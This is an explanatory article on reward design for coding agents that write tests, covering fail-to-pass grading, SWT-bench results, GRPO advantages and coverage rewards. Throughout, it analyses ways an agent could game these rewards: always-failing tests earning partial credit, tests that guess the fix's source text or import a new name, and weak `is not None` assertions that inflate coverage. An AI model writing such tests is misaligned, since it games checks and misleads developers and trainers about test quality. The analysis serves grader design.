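# Rewarding agents for writing tests: fail-to-pass behaviour, coverage and mutation score

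## What a test-writing task asks and how it is graded

In a test-writing task, a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) receives a software project and has to write tests for it. A program then runs the tests and computes a numerical reward from the results, and training pushes the agent towards whatever earned a high reward. Some rewards depend on whether the tests fail on broken code and pass on repaired code. Others depend on how much of the code the tests run, how many deliberately inserted faults they catch, or how well they separate right fixes from wrong ones. A test can run without errors and still be worthless, and these measures differ a good deal in how easily such a test satisfies them.

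### Tests, assertions and patches

A unit test runs one small piece of code, usually a single function, and checks the result. The manual for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing module, describes a test case as the smallest unit of testing, which checks for a specific response to particular inputs. The check is an assertion, a statement such as `assert add(2, 2) == 4` that does nothing if the condition holds and raises an error if it doesn't. A test suite is a collection of tests, and a test runner executes them and reports which passed.

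*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for writing tests from real bug reports, counts a test as failing if running it throws any error. The error can come from a violated assertion or from a mistake in the test itself, such as a misspelt variable name.

Developers keep a project's code in a repository, and users report problems there as issues, which are plain-language descriptions of what went wrong. A patch is a list of lines to remove from the code and lines to add. The agent sees the base state, which is the repository before anyone has fixed the bug. The reference fix is the developers' patch for the bug, which papers tend to call the golden or Gold patch.

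### How a reward trains an agent

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, from the first look at the repository to the submitted tests, is called a rollout. A program called the harness runs the submitted tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage, and computes the reward.

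*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and sorts rewards by whether they come from tools such as compilers and test runners, from comparison with a reference answer, or from a learned judge. It lists the results of running code as the main signal for test generation. It lists coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests execute, as a signal for fuzzing, which means running a program on many odd inputs to make it fail.

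A reward of 0.4 doesn't mean much by itself. It might be excellent for a hard task and dismal for an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, gets around this by comparison. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm gives each rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

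A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight rollouts on a task earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight earn 0, or all eight earn 1, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

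This is common, particularly on hard tasks. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the agent solves 2% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous about 85% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and its university partners, used 16 rollouts per prompt, which would lower the figure to about 72%. The 64 used in *DeepSeekMath* would lower it to about 27%, but generating 64 answers to a maths question takes far less compute than running 64 sessions in which an agent explores a repository and runs its tests.

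*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks like these "zero-variance prompts". *DAPO* samples more prompts than the batch needs and discards those whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. Adding this filter, the last of several additions, raised the system's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *Where Groups Split* (2026) tries to predict which prompts will produce mixed results. Neither approach lets the model learn anything from a group whose rollouts all get the same result. The filter discards such groups only after their rollouts have been run, while good predictions would let developers run fewer of them.

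GRPO relies entirely on differences in reward within a group of attempts. If a careful test and a worthless one get the same reward, the update does not favour the careful one. If the worthless test also scores higher than the failed attempts in its group, the update makes worthless tests more common.

### Two kinds of task

In a bug-reproduction task, the agent receives an issue and the base state, and must write a test that demonstrates the bug. *Echo* (2026), a bug-reproduction agent, uses the standard requirement that the test be fail-to-pass, meaning that it fails on the base state and passes once the reference fix is in place. The agent can run its test to check that it fails on the base state, but can't check that it passes with the reference fix, which stays hidden.

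*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on this task with GRPO. The agent submits a patch that adds the test, the exact command that runs it, and a structured "behavior contract". If the submission is invalid or the test passes on the base state, the agent may try again, up to a total of five attempts. The harness also holds a collection of attempted fixes, some correct and some wrong, and the agent never sees how its test performs on them. *Echo* treats finding the right command as a major obstacle, because real repositories scatter the details of running tests over many files and a small mismatch can stop a test from running.

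In an existing-behaviour task, the agent writes tests for a feature that lacks them. There is no bug report, and the code is assumed to work. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes a set of such tasks. One requires five tests of a document exporter, including a check that documents survive an export, a wipe of the database and a re-import.

| | Bug fixing | Bug reproduction | Existing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
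| Agent sees | Issue and base state | Issue and base state | Working repository with tests missing, a request, a script that runs tests |
| Agent submits | A fix | Tests | Tests and a list of them |
| Hidden, for grading | The developers' tests | The reference fix | The choice of code to remove, and a checklist of cases to cover |

The first two columns differ only in whether the agent writes a fix that is graded with tests, or tests that are graded with a fix. Bug-reproduction tasks therefore take little work to produce from a bug-fixing dataset, which already holds the issue, the base state, the developers' fix and usually their tests. Mündler and colleagues made their benchmark this way from SWE-bench, a popular collection of GitHub issues for bug fixing. They point out that the method works even where the developers wrote no tests, because the grading only needs the fix.

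Writing a test can go wrong in more ways than writing a fix, which either passes all the tests or doesn't. The test can be correct but unrelated to the issue, run the right code without exposing the bug, expose the bug but miss the edge cases, or fail for a reason other than the bug.

### Who knows the right answer?

All of these graders run tests, which shows whether a test passes but not whether its expected result is right. Software engineers call the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct the oracle, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns false for 1900, but only someone who knows the rule about centuries can tell that this is correct, and for most real programs nobody has written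 such a rule down.

A full description of correct behaviour would solve the problem, but a test writer needs less. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) reduces the need to one question: "should test t have passed or failed on revision R?", where a revision is one version of the code. Engineers may disagree even on the answer to this question.

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could cite to defend an expected result. In bug reproduction, one can cite the issue, where somebody described what should happen. In an existing-behaviour task, the request is often vague and the obvious thing to cite is the code. An expected result taken from the code will catch later changes to it, but it can't catch a bug that is already there.

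The issue is the better authority, but an agent can misread it. Tao and colleagues note that a clean failure on the base state shows only that the code violates the test's expectation, which may be wrong or unrelated to the issue. So during training they also run the test on the reference fix, which I think of as a partial answer key.

 It supplies the behaviour of one correct program, and other correct programs may behave differently wherever the issue leaves room.

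### One function, seven tests

A shop charges 5 for delivery and ships larger orders free. The function that works out the fee looks like this in the base state:

```python
def ship_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A customer files an issue: orders of exactly 50 should ship free, but the shop charged 5. The reference fix changes one character's worth of logic, from `total > 50` to `total >= 50`. Here are seven tests that an agent might submit:

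```python
import inspect

def test_empty():
    assert True

def test_call_only():
    assert ship_fee(60) is not None
    assert ship_fee(10) is not None

def test_always_failing():
    assert False

def test_snapshot():
    assert ship_fee(60) == 0
    assert ship_fee(10) == 5
    assert ship_fee(50) == 5

def test_source_text():
    assert ">= 50" in inspect.getsource(ship_fee)

def test_one_case():
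    assert ship_fee(50) == 0

def test_full():
    assert ship_fee(50) == 0
    assert ship_fee(49.99) == 5
    assert ship_fee(60) == 0
```

The empty test never calls the function. It is tautological, meaning it cannot fail whatever the code under test does. Crude cases are easy to spot by reading the test. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, has rules that flag tests with no assertions, tests that assert `True`, and tests that write the file they then compare against.

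Subtler cases look like real checks. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes one from an air traffic control simulator. The test checked the width of the racetrack that waiting aircraft fly, with a tolerance of 6%, but it got the expected width by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function. When a deliberate fault shrank the racetrack by 24%, the expected width shrank too, so the test passed. Such a test can still catch other faults.

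The call-only test runs the function and reaches both `return` lines, but it fails only if the function crashes or returns nothing. A version of `ship_fee` that returned 900 for every order would pass. The test is very weak, though not strictly tautological. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) sorted 8,796 assertions from agents' tests into types ranging from `x is not None` to comparison with an exact expected output. It also found that the agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them.

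How often agents write weak checks like this varies widely. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that the share of new test files with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for one agent to 67% for another. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of agents, whose test methods contained an explicit assertion more often than human developers' did, with odds ratios between 1.61 and 2.42. But that count includes any assertion in the test's own body, so the call-only test would qualify, and it misses human tests that leave the checking to a helper function. The two findings are compatible, since agents usually assert something but the assertion is often weak.

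Like the empty test, which always passes, the always-failing test ignores the function, so it still fails after the fix. It is on the list because bug reproduction first requires a failing test, and this is the easiest way to produce one.

The snapshot test records what the code does now as the expected result, bugs included. Its first two lines happen to be right, but the third expects a fee of 5 on an order of 50, which is the bug the customer complained about. The test therefore passes now and will fail once somebody fixes the bug. Models readily make this mistake. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes "misguided" tests, in which a model takes the code's faulty behaviour as intended and asserts it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that saw the buggy code wrote substantially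 fewer bug-detecting tests than models that saw the correct version. Snapshotting is still a reasonable way to write tests for correct code, and would give a decent test of the repaired function.

The source-text test searches the text of `ship_fee` for the characters `>= 50` and never runs the function. A developer could fix the bug just as well with `if total < 50: return 5` followed by `return 0`, but the test would reject that. The test is over-strict, meaning that it rejects some correct implementations because it requires more than the task does. It is also too lenient, since it would accept `total >= 500`, which contains the same characters. Over-strict tests usually look more reasonable than this one. For example, if an issue asks for an error on negative totals, a test might require an exact wording for the error message.

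Snapshot and over-strict tests are easy to confuse because both can reject a correct fix. The snapshot test rejects it because its expected result at 50 contradicts the issue. The source-text test, which is over-strict, rejects it because it requires something the issue never mentioned. A tautological test never rejects anything.

The one-case test runs the code and checks for the right result, but it needs other cases alongside it. A lazy change that makes `ship_fee` return 0 for every order would pass, even though the shop would then never charge for delivery.

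The full test closes that gap by checking just below the threshold and well above it. It would accept the rewrite with `total < 50` and reject versions that give everyone free delivery or set the threshold at 500. But it checks only three totals, so a function that charged correctly at 49.99 but shipped orders of 10 for free would still pass.

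## Failing before the fix and passing after it

To grade a bug-reproduction test, the harness runs it once on the base state and once with the reference fix in place. Each run ends in a pass (P) or a failure (F), so there are four possible transitions:

- F→P: the test fails on the base state and passes with the fix. This is a fail-to-pass test.
- F→F: the test fails both times.
- P→P: the test passes both times.
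- P→F: the test passes on the base state and fails with the fix.

Between them, the seven tests of `ship_fee` show all four.

| Test | Base state | With the reference fix | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | passes | passes | P→P |
| Call-only | passes | passes | P→P |
| Always-failing | fails | fails | F→F |
| Snapshot | passes | fails | P→F |
| Source-text | fails | passes | F→P |
| One-case | fails | passes | F→P |
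| Full | fails | passes | F→P |

An agent often submits several tests, so a benchmark also needs a rule for the whole submission. In SWT-bench, Mündler and colleagues count a submission as successful if at least one of its tests is F→P and none fails once the fix is in place. This is equivalent to combining the tests into one that fails if any part fails, and requiring the combined test to be F→P. At least one part must then fail before the fix, and every part must pass after it.

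Submitting the full test with the snapshot test therefore earns no reward, because the snapshot test fails after the fix. Submitting the full test with the empty and call-only tests succeeds, because useless tests don't count against a submission as long as another test in it reproduces the bug.

### What the rule keeps out and what it lets in

Nothing changes between the two runs except the fix. If a test's result doesn't depend on the program, it gets the same result twice, so it can't be F→P. This disposes of the empty test and the always-failing test without anyone having to read them. (A test that passes or fails at random can still get lucky. One that tosses a fair coin would come out F→P a quarter of the time.)

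Snapshot tests assert the code's current output, so they pass before the fix and can't be fail-to-pass (F→P). An F→P test has to expect behaviour that differs from what the code does now, and the obvious place for the agent to find that behaviour is the issue.

Real projects contain tests that a correct fix breaks. The existing test suites in SWT-bench have about 123 tests on average, of which an average of 1.5 go from passing to failing when the developers' fix is applied. In one case, 607 do. Some of these tests were presumably written to expect the old behaviour.

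The rule is much less strict about how thoroughly a test checks the code. The reference fix changes the result of `ship_fee` for a single total, 50. A test that runs the function must check that total to be F→P, but it needn't check any others. The one-case and full tests therefore earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the full one, even though the one-case test would also pass if `ship_fee` never charged for delivery.

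The source-text test earns the reward because the harness runs it on only one correct program. If the developers had written the equivalent `if total < 50: return 5`, the test would have failed both before and after the fix and earned nothing. The agent can't see the developers' fix, but `>= 50` is the most obvious repair and therefore a good guess.

Few agents would search the source for `>= 50`, but they can also guess at the developers' fix in more reasonable-looking tests, for instance by requiring a particular list order where any order would do. The test is F→P if the guess matches the fix. Otherwise it is F→F and earns the same reward as `assert False`.

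### Does a crash count as a failure?

SWT-bench counts any error as a failure, including a crash before the test reaches its assertion. Most of these crashes are harmless because they also happen with the fix in place. For example, a misspelt variable, a syntax error or a missing package breaks the test in both runs, which makes it F→F. Crashes that the fix itself removes are a problem because they can make the test F→P.

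Suppose that the developers, while they were correcting the threshold, had also given it a name:

```python
FREE_FROM = 50

def ship_fee(total):
    if total >= FREE_FROM:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Now consider this test, assuming that the function lives in a file called `shop.py`:

```python
def test_new_name():
    from shop import FREE_FROM
```

On the base state there is no `FREE_FROM`, so the import raises an error and the test fails. With the fix in place, the import works and the test passes. It is F→P, and it never works out a delivery fee. It would pass just as happily if `FREE_FROM` were 500. (The source-text test would earn nothing against this version of the fix, because the characters `>= 50` no longer appear inside the function.)

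The agent would need to know the name `FREE_FROM` in advance. Sometimes the issue suggests a name, and the model may also remember the fix, since SWT-bench consists of old issues from public projects. Mündler and colleagues checked for this by comparing issues from before and after GPT-4's training cutoff in April 2023. GPT-4 produced an F→P test for 8.4% of the earlier issues and 4.8% of the later ones, but the sample was too small to show that the difference was real (p was about 37%). For newer models, the later issues may also predate the training cutoff.

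A harness could instead require a failed assertion. Test runners already provide some of the information needed to check this. Python's *unittest* reports a false assertion as a "failure" and any other exception as an "error", so a harness could accept only the failures and give `test_new_name` no reward.

But many valid tests fail by crashing. If the issue reports that `ship_fee` raises a `TypeError` on an empty basket, the natural test calls the function on an empty basket and checks the fee. On the base state, that test crashes before it reaches the check. If the issue asks for a new function, any test of it will crash until the function exists. Mündler and colleagues note that errors are common when the repository lacks the functionality that the test targets.

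A harness that accepted only `AssertionError` would also wrongly reject some tests of error handling. With *pytest*, another popular Python test runner, a developer can state that a call should raise a `ValueError`. If the call raises a `TypeError` in the base state instead, that exception passes through and the test crashes, even though it has found the bug it was written to catch. If the call raises nothing, *pytest* raises its own exception, which isn't an `AssertionError` either.

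The stricter rule is also easy to get around:

```python
def test_new_name_again():
    import shop
    assert hasattr(shop, "FREE_FROM")
```

This test fails on an assertion and passes with the fix, but it checks as little as the import does. Requiring an assertion would therefore reject valid tests for crash bugs while stopping only agents that don't think to use `hasattr`. Counting every error as a failure seems the better choice for a reward, provided the harness reruns the test with the fix.

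A more promising idea is to check whether the failure looks like the one in the issue. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews its failing tests this way before submitting them. The agent checks whether the test targets what the issue describes, whether the failure comes from the test's logic rather than a syntax error or a broken setup, and whether the error message or exception type matches the report. A `TypeError` would be fine if the issue is about a `TypeError`, but an `ImportError` would look suspicious if the issue is about delivery charges. However, a language model makes these judgements, and it can misread an issue during the review just as it can while writing the test.

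### SWT-bench and its first results

SWT-bench takes its data from SWE-bench, which collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. SWE-bench kept the 2,294 that developers had merged and that resolved an issue, changed a test file, and came with at least one fail-to-pass (F→P) test.

Mündler and colleagues then found 311 cases in which the developers' tests didn't reliably pass on the developers' own fix. For example, some Django tests occasionally received a server error unrelated to the code, and some slow tests of the algebra library SymPy timed out. Removing these cases leaves 1,983 instances. The 2024 results come from Lite, a subset of 276 instances that keeps costs down.

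Early scores were low. Given the issue and some relevant files, GPT-4 succeeded on 3.6% of issues when it had to write its tests in the standard patch format, partly because more than half of its patches were malformed. A more error-tolerant format raised this to 9.4%. *LIBRO*, an older method designed for reproducing bugs, reached 14.1%.

SWE-agent, a coding agent designed to fix bugs, did better than *LIBRO* with little changed except its instructions. It succeeded on 15.9% of issues. A second version, which Mündler and colleagues call SWE-agent+, was also instructed to run its tests before submitting them, and it succeeded on 18.5%.

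SWE-agent+ wrote at least one test that failed before the fix for about 128 of the 276 issues (46.4%). For about 53 of these, at least one such test passed after the fix. Two of the 53 did not count as successes because another test in the submission failed after the fix, which left 51.

SWE-agent was no more likely to reproduce the issues it fixed than the ones it didn't, even though both tasks require understanding what went wrong. It reproduced 44 issues and fixed 50, but only 7 issues were in both groups. About 8 would be in both if the two outcomes were unrelated.

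The results in *ReProAgent* suggest why. Its agent tries to locate the faulty code before writing a test. On Lite, it reproduced 68% of the issues for which it found the right location, but also 51% of the others. An agent can write a test showing that an order of 50 costs too much without knowing which line is to blame, but to fix the bug it has to change code that affects the price.

Mündler and colleagues also used generated tests to filter out incorrect fixes. SWE-agent wrote both the fixes and the tests, and they kept a fix only if every test was F→P or P→P when they applied it. This more than doubled precision, the share of kept fixes that were correct, to 47.8%. But recall was only 20%, so the filter discarded four out of every five correct fixes. That could suit a team with too many proposed fixes to read, but it's a poor choice for a team that needs a particular bug fixed today.

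### Where the task stands in 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then, although several of the headline numbers aren't comparable. In March 2026, the SWT-Bench leaderboard listed IBM's e-Otter++, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 52.5% on Lite. It also listed Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen at 89.1%, but in a separate ranking. That ranking appears to be for systems that write stand-alone scripts and don't have to fit their tests into the project's own test framework, which is often a large part of the work.

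Zhang and colleagues report 58.4% on Lite for *ReProAgent*, using the small model GPT-5-mini at an average cost of $0.14 per issue. However, their total covers only 267 of Lite's 276 issues. If the missing nine were all failures, the figure would be 56.5%, still ahead of e-Otter++.

On SWT-bench Verified, a subset that people have checked for clear descriptions, *ReProAgent* reached 70.3%. Zhang and colleagues report that this beats every system in their comparison, which leaves out some higher scores. LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) claims 84% for its own system and credits 75.8% to the team behind OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. LogicStar helped create the benchmark. Its system combines several agents and models using proprietary tools, so outsiders can't easily tell what produced the 84%.

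Comparing agents that use the same model is more informative. With GPT-5-mini, OpenHands scored 62.4% on Verified and 38.0% on Lite, so *ReProAgent*'s extra machinery added about 8 points on Verified and 20 on Lite. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands on Lite themselves and took its Verified score from the leaderboard.

Most of the benefit seems to come from running the tests and reviewing the results. When Zhang and colleagues removed that stage in an experiment with the model Qwen3-Coder, success on Lite fell from 56.9% to 18.8%. Removing any other stage lowered success by less than 10 points. The experiment removed the repeated test runs and the review together, so it doesn't isolate the review's contribution.

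The choice of model matters too. OpenHands (2026) uses SWT-bench to measure software testing in its index of language models, and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first on that benchmark in January. About three months later, *The OpenHands Index*, by Michelini and Neubig, called Claude "the run-away winner" on testing.

TDD-Bench Verified is a second benchmark for the same task. Ahmed and colleagues at IBM built it from 449 Python issues and named it after test-driven development, the practice of writing a test before the code that should pass it. The same group makes the Otter systems. Otter looks for the faulty code, plans a test and then revises it. Otter++ varies the prompt, generates several tests and selects one. E-Otter++ also uses the results of running the tests. Zhang and colleagues give SWT-bench Lite scores with GPT-4o of 23.3% for Otter, 29.0% for Otter++ and 40.2% for E-Otter++, so the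 largest gain again came with the version that runs its tests.

All of this concerns Python. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) applies the same success rule to 1,963 issues in eight languages and tests 12 combinations of agent and model on a subset of 340. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding on 65.3% of issues overall, 82.5% in Python and 52.5% in C++.

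Python scores were above the overall average in all 12 combinations, while Go and C++ scores were below it in all 12. Results from Python alone therefore make the task look easier than it is. The figures for each language are rough, because the subset has only 40 or 45 issues per language and one issue moves a score by more than two points. The C++ projects are also the largest in the collection, averaging almost a million lines of code, so the language may not be the main difficulty.

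The agent program around the model can matter more than the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 11.8% of issues when run in a multilingual version of SWE-agent and on 55.3% when run in a multilingual version of OpenHands. Kusama and colleagues suggest that the OpenHands version may do better because it can run general commands and revise its work in response.

These results also show that agents now fail in a different way.

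| System | Issues | Some test fails on the base state | Some test is F→P | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBRO*, GPT-4 | SWT-bench Lite | 60.1% | 15.2% | 14.1% |
| SWE-agent+, GPT-4 | SWT-bench Lite | 46.4% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Multi-SWT-Bench subset | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Multi-SWT-Bench subset | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% |

In 2024, unsuccessful submissions almost always lacked an F→P test. Claude Code with Opus 5 produced one for about 270 of the 340 issues, but for 48 of those 270 it also submitted a test that failed with the fix in place, which made the whole submission unsuccessful. It lost about one issue in seven to this rule, while SWE-agent+ had lost only two issues.

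The rule makes sense if a developer uses the tests to accept or reject fixes, because one bad test will reject a correct fix even if the others are good. It may be too harsh as a training reward, because a submission with four good tests and one bad one gets zero, the same as a submission of `assert False`.

### What an agent can check without the fix

SWT-bench can check that a test fails before the fix and passes after it because every bug in the benchmark already has a fix. An agent working on a task, like a developer with a new bug report, doesn't have the fix yet, so it can't check that the test passes afterwards.

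Checking that a test fails before the fix is still useful. A test that passes on the base state can never be F→P, so an agent that sees its test pass knows it has to try again. But when the test fails, the agent learns only that it may have succeeded, because a test that always fails also gets through this check. The retries that Tao and colleagues give their agent have the same limitation, since they send back a test that passes on the base state but accept `assert False`.

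Ranking systems only by how often their tests fail before the fix would give the wrong order. LIBRO produced an initially failing test for 60.1% of issues and SWE-agent+ for 46.4%, yet SWE-agent+ reproduced more bugs.

Without access to the fix, *LIBRO* generates five tests, runs them on the base state, and picks the one whose error most resembles the issue. Mündler and colleagues compared this with a selector that knew which of five tests would succeed. A single attempt by GPT-4 succeeded on 9.4% of issues, *LIBRO* on 14.1%, and the selector with that knowledge on 20.3%. Matching the error to the issue therefore achieved a little under half of the improvement over a single attempt that the fix would have made possible.

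Reading the fix is much less useful than running tests on it. In another experiment, on 172 issues, Mündler and colleagues gave GPT-4 either the reference fix or an incorrect one, along with the files that fix changed. Success rose from 8.1% to 10.5% with either fix. Telling the model which test file to edit raised success to 15.1%.

A training harness has the reference fix, so it can withhold the reward until a test fails before the fix and passes after it (F→P). On a hard task, however, all the rollouts may earn zero, and then GRPO gets no learning signal. Partial credit, such as 0.2 for any test that fails on the base state and 1 for an F→P test, could provide some signal, but it would also reward tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the bug.

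This is a bigger problem with GRPO than the small bonus suggests, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two submit `assert False` and earn the 0.2 bonus, while six submit tests that pass on the base state and earn nothing. The mean reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the two always-failing tests each get an advantage of about +1.73. Two tests that reproduced the bug would get the same advantage if the other six scored zero. Cutting the bonus from 0.2 to 0.01 would not change these advantages.

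Real successes in the same group weaken the effect. With one success, three always-failing tests and four tests that pass on the base state, the mean reward is 0.2 and the always-failing tests get an advantage of zero. But the designer added the bonus for tasks where successes are rare, and on those tasks the bonus trains the agent to write `assert False`.

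## Code coverage as a reward

If an agent gets a small bonus for any failing test, it learns to write `assert False`. A coverage reward also gives partial credit, but for running the code, regardless of what the tests check.

### Lines, branches and changed lines

Line coverage is the number of executable lines that the tests run, divided by the number of executable lines in the code. Branch coverage looks at decisions instead. Each `if` can go two ways, and branch coverage is the share of these outcomes that the tests produce. The two measures come apart when an `if` has no `else`, as in this rewrite of the repaired function:

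```python
def ship_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

An order of 60 runs all four lines of the body, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50% because the condition is never false.

Path coverage is stricter still, since it counts every route through the code. Mündler and colleagues consider it the best measure in principle but useless in practice, because the number of routes grows exponentially. Ten independent `if` statements in a row give 1,024 routes. SWT-bench therefore uses line coverage.

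It also restricts the count to the lines that matter for the bug. The average project in the benchmark has over 300,000 lines, and one new test would barely change the coverage of the whole. Change coverage counts only the lines that the reference fix removes or adds, with a modified line counting as one of each:

change coverage = (removed lines that run more often + added lines that run more often) ÷ (removed lines + added lines)

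"More often" means more often with the agent's tests than without them. The harness counts runs of the removed lines on the base state and runs of the added lines on the fixed code. In symbols:

ΔC = ( |{l ∈ Xr : C(R, S ∪ T, l) > C(R, S, l)}| + |{l ∈ Xa : C(R′, S ∪ T, l) > C(R′, S, l)}| ) ÷ ( |Xr| + |Xa| )

Here R is the base state and R′ is the fixed code. S is the project's old tests, T is the agent's tests, and C(R, S, l) is the number of times line l runs when S runs on R. Xr and Xa are the removed and added lines, excluding lines such as documentation that neither the old tests nor the developers' new tests run.

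The formula compares run counts because the old tests already run about 70% of the lines in the code to be patched. If only newly reached lines earned credit, a good new test of a line that an old test already runs would earn nothing. In the shop's project, an old test with an order of 60 would already run the `if` line of `ship_fee`. A new test with an order of 50 runs it once more, so the line earns credit.

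### Coverage on successful and failed attempts

On the issues where SWE-agent+ succeeded, its change coverage averaged 69.4%, close to the 72.0% of the developers' own tests. On the issues where it failed, the average was 18.0%.

This is weaker support for a coverage reward than it looks. A fail-to-pass test has to react to the fix, which nearly always means running the changed lines, so successful tests were bound to have high coverage. A coverage reward assumes the reverse, that a test with high coverage is a good one. SWE-agent+ failed on 225 of the 276 issues. Change coverage on those issues averaged only 18.0%, but there were so many of them that their combined coverage slightly exceeded that of the 51 successes. A reward proportional to change coverage would therefore have given over half its total to tests that didn't reproduce the bug.

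Change coverage can also rank agents in the wrong order. Aider, another coding agent, had slightly higher change coverage over all issues than SWE-agent+ (27.8% against 27.6%), but it reproduced fewer of the bugs (12.7% against 18.5%). When Mündler and colleagues showed GPT-4 a fix before it wrote its test, its change coverage was higher with the reference fix than with an incorrect one (18.4% against 13.2%), but its success rate at reproducing bugs was the same.

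### Why trainers want it anyway

Measuring coverage takes little compute. The harness runs the tests once with a tool that records which lines execute, and it needs no second version of the program.

Coverage also gives partial credit. Eight test suites for a long function will rarely have exactly the same coverage, so GRPO usually has some difference in reward to train on.

The main appeal of coverage as a reward is probably that it makes many more training tasks available. It needs only code that runs, so almost any function in a public repository can be used, whereas a fail-to-pass reward needs a bug, a fix and a description of what went wrong.

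### What the seven tests would earn

The repaired `ship_fee` has three lines to run: the `if`, `return 0` and `return 5`. (The `def` line runs when Python loads the file, so the table leaves it out.)

| Test | Lines run | Branches taken | Change coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Call-only | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Always-failing | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Snapshot | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
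| Source-text | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| One-case | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 100% |
| Full | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% |

Coverage catches the source-text test, which satisfied the fail-to-pass rule. But it doesn't distinguish the full test from the call-only test, which would accept a delivery fee of 900. Measuring branches instead of lines doesn't help, and change coverage is even less selective here, because any call to the function runs the one line that the fix changed.

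Line coverage also ranks the call-only test above the one-case test, even though only the one-case test reproduces the bug. If four rollouts in a group of eight submit the call-only test and four submit the one-case test, GRPO gives the call-only tests an advantage of +1 and the one-case tests −1.

In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) give coverage no weight in their reward for unit tests because of this weakness. They train mainly on mutation score, the share of deliberately broken copies of the program that the tests catch. In their view, coverage is highly correlated with mutation score but strictly weaker. A test has to run a faulty line to catch the fault, but it can run the line without catching anything. They also say that rewarding coverage invites gaming with assertions like `f(x) is not None`, though this is a prediction, since none of the models they compare was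 trained on coverage.

The prediction is plausible because rewarding coverage can discourage good assertions. Suppose the harness rewards coverage only if the test passes, and the agent works out the exact expected result correctly 80% of the time. A test that asserts the exact result then gets the reward 80% of the time, while one that asserts `is not None` gets the same reward every time. Rewarding coverage from failing tests too would only partly fix this, because a failed assertion stops the test before it reaches any later calls.

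### Training on coverage

Huang and colleagues name two systems that train on coverage. TestCTRL optimizes a learned coverage reward, while TestDecision rewards each test for the coverage it adds beyond that of earlier tests.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TestDecision*, have the model write a suite one test at a time. If cov(S) is the number of lines or branches that a suite S covers, the marginal gain of a new test t is:

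gain(t) = cov(S ∪ {t}) − cov(S)

Finding the K tests with the highest combined coverage is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. But always adding the test that increases coverage the most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. At each step, adding all K tests from the best suite would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible, so at least one of them must close at least 1/K of it, and the test with the largest gain does at least as well. After K steps, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the initial gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. With five tests, the guarantee is about 67%.

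The guarantee assumes that each step adds the best next test, which a language model may fail to find. It also applies only to coverage. Suppose a suite for `ship_fee` already tests an order of 60, which runs two of the three lines, and a test of an order of 10 adds the third. A test of an order of 50 then adds no coverage, although it is the only one of the three that would expose the customer's bug.

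Wang and colleagues turned to training because prompting hadn't worked. In a pilot study on 3,909 Python functions, they told three open models which lines and branches their tests had missed. For the strongest, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, line coverage was 52.3% with this feedback and 52.4% without it, and mutation score was 33.8% in both cases. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.6 points of branch coverage, but the share of its tests with valid syntax fell from 96.5% to 90.5%.

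Their reward combines the marginal gain with a penalty for tests that don't run properly. Training on it raised branch coverage by at least 38% over the untrained models (the abstract gives 52% as the largest improvement, the introduction 66%). The trained models also found 58% to 95% more bugs, so training on coverage can produce useful tests. Models already tend to write assertions, and if they keep doing so as their tests reach more of the code, the tests will check more of it.

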